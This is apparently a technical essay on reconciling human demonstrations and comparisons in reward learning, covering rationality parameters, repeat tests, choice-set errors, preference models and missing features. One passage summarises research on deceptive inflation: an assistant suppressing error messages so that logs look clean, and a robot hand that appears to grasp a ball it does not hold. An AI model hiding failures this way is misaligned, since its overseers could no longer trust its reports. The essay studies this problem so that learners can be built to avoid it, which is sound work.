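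Underestimating β can also do harm. When Ghosal and colleagues measured error in the learned weights instead of regret, they found that too low a β increased it. It can also lead a learner that chooses its own questions to ask the wrong ones. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and a learner that assumed 1 for both did worse mainly because of which feedback type it chose to request.

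A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained a learner on each demonstrator under each of the four assumed values. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. With 15 demonstrations, assuming the correct value mattered more, though a slight underestimate still worked better than a slight overestimate. Both sets of results come mostly from small grids, but guessing low seems a reasonable default for an engineer who cannot calibrate β.

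### Seven people and a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven users. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which the screen displayed as points per colour. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by advancing the grid six steps per second and keeping the agent moving in its last direction if the user pressed no key. For comparisons, the users had unlimited time, a trace of each path, and a count of the steps on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

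Calibrated β values beat β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and by more when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34), because the users answered almost perfectly. If the significance test treated all 35 trials as independent, as the error bars do, the p-values are too small, because each person's five trials are alike.

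The study shows that people's reliability can differ greatly between feedback types and that calibration can detect this. It can't show that demonstrations are usually noisier, because the interface made them noisier here. The comparisons were also easier than real ones, since users could calculate the right answer from the points and step counts on the screen. People have no such numbers for how much they mind coffee near a laptop. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings it may be hard to get people to adopt a reward that isn't their own. A β from calibration may then describe how well someone follows a scoring rule, which may differ from how reliably they pursue their own wishes.

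### Why a low β does not prove noise

Calibration yields a number for any behaviour, including behaviour that isn't noisy. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and fitted β to them anyway. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, "extremal" people judged a trajectory by its most intense moments, and optimistic people overrated the chance of good outcomes. (How such biases work is a matter for the checks on the human model.)

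Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and the extremal bias. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. For optimism, fitting β was no better than using the default.

Part of the explanation is that a β calibrated on the known reward also has to fit the unknown one. The best-fitting β was nearly the same across rewards for myopic people but varied for optimistic people. When people were strongly optimistic, no candidate reward reproduced their behaviour well either. But a stable β and a close fit don't guarantee success. For extremely myopic people, the learner had both and still recovered their rewards worse than it could have, because every candidate reward fitted about equally well.

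A low β therefore means only that the assumed reward and formula explain the person's behaviour badly. Slips, a bias or a missing feature can all cause this, which a later check makes use of. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human comparisons, also criticises using a single fixed β, because it treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. It proposes varying β so that responses likely to reflect a bias count for less, which requires a way to identify those responses.

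### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question measures the noise in a person's answers without assuming any reward function. If the person picks the careful route with probability p each time, independently, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is one half for someone who answers by flipping a coin and close to zero for someone with a consistent bias.

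The engineer can use this to check the unresolved part of the robot arm example, by having the person demonstrate the task twice on each of ten desks, with other tasks in between. Suppose they take the quick route both times on eight desks and the careful route both times on two. If each choice were a coin flip, the probability of all ten pairs matching would be 1 in 1,024. The person still takes the careful route 2 times in 10 overall, but the demonstrations now look deliberate, and noise no longer explains why they contradict the comparisons. If half the pairs had differed, the engineer would have good reason to discount the demonstrations and collect more comparisons.

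Real comparisons can be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal history, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. This difference fits the Boltzmann model, in which close calls are noisier, but with so few judgements it could be due to chance. If the other 32% of cases were all reversals caused by random slips, a slip rate of 20% per judgement would account for them. But some participants may have settled on "about the same" or changed their minds.

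People who remember their first answer to a repeated question may give it again to seem consistent. Other questions should therefore come between the first asking and the repeat, and swapping the left and right options on the screen also helps. A long gap lets memory fade but gives people time to change what they want.

### Separating slips from changes of mind

Psychologists who study choices between gambles have built a family of models for this purpose. In a true-and-error model, each response has two sources: the preference the person holds at the time, and a chance of responding against it by misreading, forgetting or pressing the wrong button. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, gives an example in which 100 people answer the same question twice in one session:

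| | A the second time | B the second time |
|---|---|---|
| A the first time | 65 | 10 |
| B the first time | 10 | 15 |

On each occasion, 75% of people choose A, and 20% switch between the two occasions. Let e be the error rate, the same for people who truly prefer A and those who truly prefer B. A switch takes exactly one error, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.20 and e = 0.113. The share p who truly prefer A then follows from 0.75 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which gives p = 0.82, so about 18% truly prefer B. If the four counts had been 64, 16, 16 and 4, the model would fit perfectly with everyone preferring A and an error rate of 20%, and every choice of B would be an error.

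Under the model, errors should cause as many switches from A to B as from B to A, so counts of 5 and 20 would contradict it. But a single question can't determine p if people who prefer A and people who prefer B may have different error rates. Any p between about 0.65 and 0.85 then fits the table perfectly, and the table rules out only the extremes, such as everyone preferring A.

To test one person instead of a group, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) assume in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* that preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks. An engineer can copy this design by running several sessions and asking each question twice in each. Differences between the two answers within a session measure slips. If the person answers consistently within each session but differently between sessions, they have probably changed their mind,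 and no value of β describes that change well.

With equal error rates, the equation for p rearranges to

p = (P − e) / (1 − 2e)

where P is the observed share. Suppose repeats of both the demonstrations and the comparisons differ 18% of the time, so that e is 0.1. The careful route's share in demonstrations then falls from 20% to 12.5%, and its share in comparisons rises from 90% to 100%. Removing the noise has widened the disagreement. The correction always moves a share away from 50%, so it never brings a minority over the line. Even with unequal error rates, as long as each is below one half, an observed 20% implies a true share below 40%.

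A conflict can still turn out to be largely error in one feedback type. Experimenters have long known that people often choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other. In *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, Schmidt and Hey (2004) had participants choose between gambles on three occasions and price them on two. They classed a considerable fraction of the reversals as pricing errors, while errors in choosing played only a minor role. A reward learner whose data show that pattern should give more weight to the choices than to the prices.

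Repeating a question does not reveal mistakes that people make every time. Birnbaum describes an earlier experiment in which two people chose, in all 60 trials, a gamble that could never pay more than the alternative and would sometimes pay less. They were almost perfectly consistent on other questions too. They probably made this mistake because they habitually looked for the safe option without comparing the prizes. A true-and-error model counts such a choice as a true preference, and Birnbaum warns that "true" here does not mean correct.

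The same limit applies to ratings of chatbots. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any repeat test while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant. They also found that, in a dataset where people rate how harmful requests are from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of this may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, an engineer who filters out noisy raters should check whether doing so also changes the preferences that the data appear to show.

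### Methods that tolerate wrong answers

Several recent methods learn from comparisons without first identifying the wrong ones. Each makes assumptions about the errors, and whether it helps with a conflict between feedback types depends on those assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that each answer flips with the same known probability ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language models called robust DPO. It multiplies the training loss for the recorded answers by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss for the reversed answers, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. This is the same algebra as the true-and-error correction, and it is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the answers carry no information. The repeat test can provide a value for ε if all answers are equally likely to flip.

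Errors may not be equally likely on every comparison. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts two simulated teachers. One follows the Bradley–Terry formula and errs mostly on close calls. The other flips easy and hard comparisons alike, which produces answers that no reward function can explain. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds errors that depend on what the trajectories look like, such as when a layperson fails to notice that two are similar. If people misjudge fast trajectories more often than slow ones, a single error rate ε will be wrong for both.

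*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that doesn't use probabilities. It starts with a large set of candidate rewards and receives comparisons in batches, usually of ten. Each candidate gets one vote for every answer it agrees with. The engineer sets a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of wrong answers expected in any batch. With γ at 20%, a candidate needs eight votes out of ten to survive. If it needed all ten, a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the true reward. Xie and colleagues prove that the true reward always survives, no matter which answers are wrong, provided that no batch exceeds the limit.

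The tests of the method used simulated people whose answers were flipped at random. In a task where a two-legged figure learns to walk, flipping 30% of the answers lowered the score of a learner based on the earlier PEBBLE method from 444 to 277. The score of batch cutting fell only from 459 to 417. In these tests γ equalled the true error rate. When the true rate was 20%, setting γ to 0 hurt performance badly and setting it to 30% hurt it little, so here too it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

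However, the limit applies to every batch, not to the average. If a person errs independently on 20% of answers, a batch of ten contains more than two errors 32% of the time. With γ at 20%, the chance that ten batches all stay within the limit is therefore 2%. Raising γ to 30% increases that chance to about 28%. Rewards close to the true one may survive and serve almost as well, but an engineer who relies on the guarantee should set γ well above the error rate that repeats suggest.

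The proof does not require errors to be random, so it also covers a person who is consistently wrong about certain pairs. But if someone always misjudges the same two pairs in ten, the true reward gets eight votes, while a reward that reproduces the misjudgement gets ten. The method keeps both, and further batches of the same kind will never distinguish them. It therefore keeps the true reward without showing whether the errors were random or came from a bias.

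Calling a disagreement noise can hide evidence that it has another cause. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two datasets of human comparisons, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, people's answers contradicted the task's official reward in 60% and 55% of cases. The paper describes the annotations as exceptionally noisy. But apart from sampling error, noise alone cannot push the rate of contradiction above 50%. If the datasets are large enough to make chance unlikely, people tended to choose the trajectories with the lower official reward, either because they consistently misjudged what they saw or because they cared about something the reward does not measure.

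## Checking the assumptions about how the person chooses

If the person with the robot arm takes the same route whenever they repeat a demonstration, random slips no longer explain why their demonstrations favour the quick route and their comparisons favour the careful one, so the engineer should examine the rest of the human model. The formula assumes that the person could have produced every trajectory in the choice set, that they foresaw where each action would lead, and that they judged what really happened. A conflict arises when one of these assumptions holds for one feedback type and fails for the other.

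### Options the person did not have

The engineer has to guess the choice set of a demonstration, meaning the options the person was choosing among, and the usual guess is every trajectory the robot can physically make. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) show how a wrong guess can mislead a robot. In their example, flashy packaging leads a shopper to notice only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

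The same thing can happen at the desk. Say the arm can carry the coffee around the laptop, high above it or low over it. The person wants the cup far from the laptop but can't manage the twist of the wrist that going around requires, so they pass high above. The learner has two candidate rewards. "Far" gives the low, high and around routes 0, 1 and 2 points, and "near" gives them 0, −1 and −2. With β = 1 and no initial leaning, the learner's conclusion depends on the options it assumes:

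| Assumed options | Probability of "far" after one demonstration | After ten identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high (correct) | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Low, high and around | 50% | 50% |
| High and around | 27% | under 0.1% |

With all three options, the high route ranks second under either reward, so the learner learns nothing when the person chooses it. If the learner leaves out the low route, the high route becomes the worst choice for someone who wants distance. Ten demonstrations then make the learner almost certain of the wrong reward.

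Freedman and colleagues classify errors about which options a person could choose from (the choice set) by how the assumed set overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person could choose the best option from the two sets combined. They simulated 24 random cases of each type of error in grids where an agent heads for a goal, loses reward with every step and should avoid lava. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the real choice set, so it can be negative if an error happens to help.

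| Label | Could the person give the best option? | Assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the largest being 24.7. In those cases the person's feedback was the worst element of the assumed set, as in the bottom row of the table for the coffee example.

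Swapping the real and assumed sets of options turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would give the same feedback from either set and both directions of error are equally likely. The theorem does not cover engineers who always assume the full set, because they err in only one direction. But if the person can produce the best trajectory, assuming too many options tends to help slightly, because the chosen trajectory is better than all the extra ones.

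Problems arise when the best trajectory is unavailable or the person never considers it. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This excluded a route that avoided the lava altogether, so they demonstrated a long route through lava, and the regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider people who steer an assistive arm with a joystick and spill most of the coffee even in their best attempts. They prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, a learner that assumes too large a set can become certain of the wrong reward, whereas one that assumes too small a set at worst learns nothing. The advice differs mainly because the demonstrators differ in ability, with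 a large set suiting people who can show what they want and a small set suiting people who can't. When demonstrations contradict comparisons, limited ability is a serious possibility, so a small set is the safer assumption for the demonstrations.

The two papers' results on confidence also conflict. Freedman and colleagues report that assuming too small a set of options made the learner overconfident on average, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the learner underconfident. The proof is easier to believe, because a learner that assumes the person had only one option learns nothing when the person takes it.

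Jonnavittula and Losey build a small set by taking the person's own demonstrations and generating clumsier versions: slightly deformed paths, paths with fewer joystick inputs, and paths with steadier inputs. They tested this with ten students on three tasks that the students could not demonstrate properly. A learner that assumed every trajectory was available copied the students' limitations. The learner with the small set estimated the weights more accurately and behaved better. But because the method treats better alternatives as out of reach, it may mistake someone who deliberately leaves a modest gap for someone who tried but failed to leave a wide one.

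*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* replaces the set of all trajectories with the agent's own behaviour and assumes that the person prefers a good demonstration to anything the agent does, now or later. This is practical, but the assumption becomes false once the agent outperforms a clumsy demonstrator.

An option is probably unavailable to the person if they never demonstrate the trajectory they want but choose it when the engineer shows it next to a recording of their own attempt. Waiting for the person to demonstrate everything they can do takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone with two possible trajectories and a β of 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. Asking for the careful route directly is quicker. In the calibration example, the person took it 7 times out of 10 when told that it scored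 more, so they were able to steer it. Like the shopper, who could have reached the cheap peanuts, they may still not have thought of it originally. The engineer can test this by playing a recording of the careful route before collecting new demonstrations.

Sometimes the person chooses something outside the assumed choice set, which proves the set wrong. Freedman and colleagues advise falling back on a safe default behaviour in that case. A learner that assumes every trajectory is available can't detect a wrong set this way, because no choice can fall outside it.

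### What a comparison measures

A comparison has no hidden options, but the formula can still be wrong about what the person weighs. Researchers often show short clips, called segments, instead of complete trajectories. The standard model scores a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the segment departs from the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the total reward still obtainable from state s by acting optimally. If every action has a certain outcome, then

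regret(segment) = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

A segment of optimal actions has zero regret, and any mistake makes the regret positive. When outcomes are partly random, regret is instead the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps, so bad luck after a good decision does not increase it.

The two models can rank the same pair of segments in opposite orders. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. It can collect each coin only once. Two segments start four moves from the destination. In segment A, the van drives two moves towards the destination. In segment B, the van drives two moves away from it and collects a coin on each move.

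| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | 0 |
| V(start) | 46 | 46 |
| V(end) | 48 | 44 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of being preferred under partial return | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of being preferred under regret | 88% | 12% |

Most people would probably pick A. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic pair, in which one car scrapes a wall while escaping a crash and another is about to hit a wall at speed. Partial return ranks the second car higher.

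Suppose a person judges by regret but the learner assumes partial return. The learner can explain their preference for A only by attaching reward to the moves themselves, so it concludes that they value being near the destination for its own sake. The demonstration formula avoids this error because Q already includes what happens later. The learner therefore infers different rewards from the two types of feedback, even though the person's wishes are the same in both.

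Comparing segments of equal length can cause another false conflict. Under partial return, adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the person's answers, because both segments gain the same amount. But raising the van's reward per move from −1 to +1 makes it worth driving around forever. A reward learned from such comparisons may therefore predict that the person would dawdle, which their demonstrations contradict. Skalse and colleagues' result that segment comparisons fully determine the reward relies on segments of different lengths.

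Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the van's rewards as amounts of money. They scored each model by its average log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a lower loss, 0.62, and the regret model had the lowest, 0.57. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment with the greater improvement in the van's position.

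These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the answer the person gave, so neither model predicts individual answers well. But over the whole dataset the gap adds up to about 90 units of log-likelihood, which is hard to dismiss even though each person contributed dozens of answers. Regret also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when the training sets were small, while both models always led to it when the sets were large. If anything, the setup favoured partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected extra pairs specifically to help it.

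The regret model assumes that people know V, which requires them to know the best way to continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. Their bootstrapped return is the sum of rewards in the segment plus the person's own estimate of V(end), right or wrong. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so the person prefers a step to the left. A learner that uses regret with the correct map infers a large reward on the left edge. A learner that uses bootstrapped return estimates the person's V separately from the reward, so it attributes the preference to a false belief in V and infers the correct reward.

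Marklund and Van Roy confirmed this in a simulation of two people with the same goal and different beliefs. Even on a grid of only 25 squares, reducing the error in the reward to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons, more than any one person will answer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same choice model, but the need for data remains an obstacle in practice. Comparing segments that end in the same state needs less data, because the person's estimate of V(end) then cancels out.

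People may not follow any one of these formulas by nature. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed which model people's answers resembled by displaying the relevant totals, training people, and, in some settings, just rewording the question. For one of the models, training failed when people had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because the procedure was tiring. The regret model fitted better in Knox and colleagues' interface, but an engineer with a different interface has to test it again.

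The engineer can check for this problem by sorting the comparisons by whether both segments end in the same state. If the conflict appears only in pairs that end in different states, people are probably judging what comes next. Partial return and regret give identical predictions for complete trajectories from the same start when outcomes are certain. The robot arm recordings show complete routes, so if the arm moves predictably, the choice between these two models can't explain the conflict there.

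### Planning errors

Short-sightedness and false beliefs about the dynamics (how the world responds to actions) usually distort demonstrations more than judgments of finished trajectories, because a person demonstrating has to predict the outcome of each move before making it, while a person judging can see how the trajectory turned out.

A false belief is enough to reproduce the original robot arm data with a single reward. Suppose the careful route is worth 1 point more than the quick one and a spill loses 20 points. The person wrongly believes the careful route has a 10% chance of causing a spill. While steering, they estimate its advantage as 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, and with β = 1.39 they take it 20% of the time. When they watch a recording of it, they see that nothing spills, so its advantage is +1, and with β = 2.20 they prefer it 90% of the time.

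Short-sightedness can reverse a choice in the same way. Suppose the careful route loses 1 point to delay immediately but prevents 2 points of worry about the laptop three steps later. If the person discounts the future by 30% per step, the prevented worry counts for only 0.69 points when they choose, so they take the quick route. When they watch the whole recording, they count the full 2 points and prefer the careful route.

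Earlier work has tried to model such errors directly. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), Reddy and colleagues (2018) attributed demonstrators' mistakes to a misunderstanding of the dynamics and proposed an algorithm to estimate it. Gong and Zhang (2020) later inferred the reward and the demonstrators' beliefs together.

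A false belief matters only where it changes the predicted outcome, and it should weaken as the person gains experience with the arm. Short-sightedness, by contrast, should get worse as the delay between a path's drawbacks and benefits grows. Since a fitted β can absorb some biases, as Ghosal and colleagues' simulations showed, a check that doesn't depend on β is better. For false beliefs, the engineer can ask the person "how often would the cup spill if you went around?" and then run the arm to check the answer. Letting the person preview a simulated result before they commit to a path should reduce both errors. If the demonstrations then agree more closely with the comparisons, the engineer has found at least part of the cause.

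The comparisons may be wrong, however. If the careful route spills one time in ten, the demonstrator's caution was justified, and a recording of a run without a spill misleads the judge. Similarly, Knox and colleagues note that a judge who looks only at outcomes will approve of a bad decision to buy a lottery ticket if the ticket happened to win. Showing the judge a sample of runs for each route, with spills at their true rate, provides the information that the demonstrator was trying to predict.

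### What the evaluator sees and believes

Comparisons can also mislead because the evaluator sees too little. Suppose the recordings come from a camera directly above the desk. While guiding the arm, the person sees that the quick route passes half a metre above the laptop and considers it safe. The recording doesn't show height, so when the same person watches the cup cross the laptop, they assume it came close. In this case, the demonstrations are more reliable than the comparisons.

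Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of partial observability. In their model, the evaluator sees only an observation of each trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and follows the Boltzmann formula with the expected reward under that belief:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(E[r | what they saw of A] − E[r | what they saw of B])))

A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will learn how good each trajectory looks. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the evaluator reads only the log. If the evaluator doesn't suspect that errors are being suppressed, they prefer an empty log to one that reports a failed installation, and the learner learns to reward hiding errors. If the evaluator is too suspicious of missing output, the assistant instead fills the log with details that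 nobody wants.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the system makes evaluators overestimate its performance by more than they would with the truly best behaviour. In overjustification, the system gives up real performance so that evaluators underestimate its performance less. They prove that if a given trajectory always produces the same observation, behaviour that looks best to evaluators but isn't truly best must show at least one of these failures when compared with truly best behaviour that doesn't look best.

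A learner can do better if it knows what the evaluator saw and believed. In four small simulated cases, the standard learner never found the best behaviour, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three. But better modelling can't always help. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the rewards for the two cases. Different reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly can then lead to very different behaviour.

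Because nobody can write down an evaluator's probability for every possible trajectory, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features a trajectory actually has, and the feedback applies the same weights to the features the evaluator believes it has. The paper applies this to a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes praised the hand for grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A standard learner rewards the hand's position, while a learner given the evaluators' beliefs attributes the praise to grasping.

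Their main theorem shows that the feedback determines the true reward if the actual features of every trajectory are a linear combination of the features the evaluator believes they see across all observations. Suppose the relevant features are speed and spilling, and the evaluator believes that every fast run spills and no slow run does. The evaluator's feedback then reveals only the sum of the two weights, so the learner can't tell how they would rate a fast run without a spill. Adding one recording that clearly shows the evaluator such a run fixes the problem.

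The theory assumes that people give numerical scores and that the engineer knows their beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a belief model can sometimes replace the true one if it is flexible enough to represent it. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI models, but do not test the idea.

An engineer can measure some of these beliefs directly by pairing the comparisons with factual questions, such as how close the cup came to the laptop, and checking the answers against the arm's sensors. An even simpler check is to repeat some of the comparisons with a second camera that shows the cup's height. If the person's preferences change, the original comparisons were misleading.

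Even with a clear view, an evaluator who doubts the robot's abilities can make choices that don't fit the regret model. Dandekar and colleagues consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better only if the car never makes mistakes. They replace the optimal Q in the regret model with the Q of the behaviour that the evaluator expects from the trained system. In a human study, they used priming to change participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed significantly.

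The driver who squeezes into small gaps but, as a passenger, prefers wide ones may trust their own reactions more than the car's. If the car really is less skilled, preferring a wide gap is sensible, and a learner shouldn't correct it as a mistake. The engineer can test this explanation by showing some participants the car's safety record before they compare rides.

### Comparing human models on held-out feedback

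After these checks, an engineer may have several plausible human models. Knox and colleagues' experiment provides a way to compare them. They divided their data into ten parts, fitted each model on nine, measured its log loss on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They knew the true reward, so they had to fit only its scale. An engineer with a real conflict doesn't know the reward and has to estimate it again for each human model:

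1. Use the same reward hypothesis space for every human model, so that a difference in score comes from the human model.
2. Fit a single reward to the training demonstrations and comparisons jointly.
3. Measure the log loss on held-out demonstrations and held-out comparisons separately.
4. Hold out whole desks or whole people instead of single responses. Otherwise the model can score well by memorising the peculiarities of one desk.

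Held-out data matter because flexible models have an advantage on the data used to fit them. For example, bootstrapped return becomes partial return when the person's estimate of V is zero everywhere, so it can never fit the training data worse than partial return does.

The choice of held-out situations matters too. The engineer might compare the false-belief model, in which the person is wrong about the risk of a spill, with the standard model that has a separate β for each feedback type. In the original data, the standard model fit the demonstrations best with β = 0, which predicts the careful route half the time. If the person takes that route in 20 of 100 new demonstrations on similar desks, the standard model has a log loss of 0.69 and the false-belief model 0.50. This only weakly supports the false-belief model, because the engineer can adjust the believed risk of a spill to match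 almost any percentage.

A much harder test of the false-belief model uses a desk where the careful route needs no awkward twist and the person says they expect no spill. With the same reward and β, the model now predicts that they will take the careful route in 80% of demonstrations, while the standard model still predicts 50%. If the person keeps taking the quick route, the false-belief model is wrong, even if it fitted the earlier desks well.

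## Checking for things the person cares about that the reward model leaves out

All the human models compared so far use the same set of candidate reward functions. If the person cares about something that none of those functions can represent, changing the model of how they choose won't resolve the conflict and may only produce a plausible but false explanation.

### How a missing feature reverses a weight

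Suppose the robot arm's reward model includes the cup's distance from the laptop but not its distance from the person's body. For the person, each extra 10 cm from the laptop adds 1 point, and each 10 cm closer to their body subtracts 2. In the demonstrations, the laptop is opposite the person, so moving the cup 10 cm away from the laptop brings it 9 cm closer to them. In the recordings used for the comparisons, the laptop is off to one side, so the same move brings the cup only 1 cm closer.

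Let ρ be the rate at which the missing feature changes with the known one across the available options. Then

fitted weight ≈ true weight + ρ × missing weight

For the demonstrations this gives 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and for the comparisons 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.8. The learner infers from the demonstrations that the person wants the cup near the laptop, and from the comparisons that they want it far away. But the person applied the same reward throughout and made no mistakes.

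Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The formula is exact for linear regression, apart from sampling error, but only approximate for choice models. Some of the cup's closeness to the person is unrelated to the laptop. In a choice model, this remainder acts like extra noise and shrinks the fitted weight towards zero, so a missing feature can also look like a low β. For example, in a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a normally distributed remainder that shifts the reward difference by a standard deviation of 2 points would shrink both weights by a little over a third, to about −0.5 and +0.5.

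The conflict appears only because ρ differs between the two types of feedback. If ρ were 0.9 in both, both fits would give −0.8 and the joint fit would pass the test with the wrong sign. Using the same desks for both types removes the environment as a possible cause, but it can hide a missing feature. The engineer should therefore vary the layout for both types together. If a feature is missing, the laptop weight will change with the layout even within the demonstrations.

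The size of the change can help identify the missing feature. If the engineer suspects closeness to the body, they can measure ρ on each desk and draw a line through the two fitted weights, plotted against ρ. Here the line's slope is −2, the missing feature's weight, and its value at ρ = 0 is 1, the true weight. A line fits any two points, so the engineer needs a third layout to test the guess. If the guess is right, a layout with ρ = 0.5 should give a fitted weight of about zero.

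Good predictions on held-out data don't rule out a missing feature if those data have the same ρ. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a system optimises it. Optimisation takes the system to situations unlike those in the data, where the known feature may no longer vary with the missing one.

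### Situational confidence

The line test requires a guess about what the reward model leaves out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a check that works without one. The method estimates β along with the weights and interprets it as situational confidence, a measure of how well any reward in the hypothesis space explains the person's input, rather than as a fixed level of noise.

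The learner keeps a joint belief b(w, β), which is a probability for every combination of weights and β. After a demonstration ξ it updates this belief by Bayes' rule, with the Boltzmann formula for whole trajectories as the likelihood:

b′(w, β) ∝ P(ξ | w, β) × b(w, β)

Values of β are comparable only on a fixed reward scale, so Bobu and colleagues require the squares of the weights in each weight vector to add up to 1. The weights then express only how much each feature matters relative to the others, and β alone expresses how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights.

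Their implementation uses 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximates the formula's sum over all trajectories with 1,500 samples. For each weight vector, the learner finds the most probable β. If that value is below a threshold ε for every vector, the learner reports that it can't explain the input. Only relative values of β matter, so Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε with a few simulated demonstrations of the same task.

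In one example, a robot arm carries a cup to a table, and the reward model has three features: efficiency, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. A simulated, optimal demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible led to a high probability for the correct weights, with the highest β. A real person's demonstration with the same goal also favoured the correct weights, but less strongly and with a somewhat lower β. The third demonstration, also simulated and optimal, kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the features. The belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

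The belief over the weights alone can be misleading when nothing fits, because its probabilities still add up to one. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, showed this with a simulated arm that knew of two goals while the user steered towards a third. The belief in one known goal quickly rose to 1, so a robot that based its help on that belief would have taken over and headed for the wrong place. The estimate of β stayed low for both goals. Their estimate is

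β = t·k / (2 × shortfall)

where t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions of the robot's action, and the shortfall is how much worse the path so far is than the best path to that goal, assuming the user finishes as well as possible. After 20 steps with three dimensions, a shortfall of 3 gives a β of 10 and a shortfall of 300 gives 0.1.

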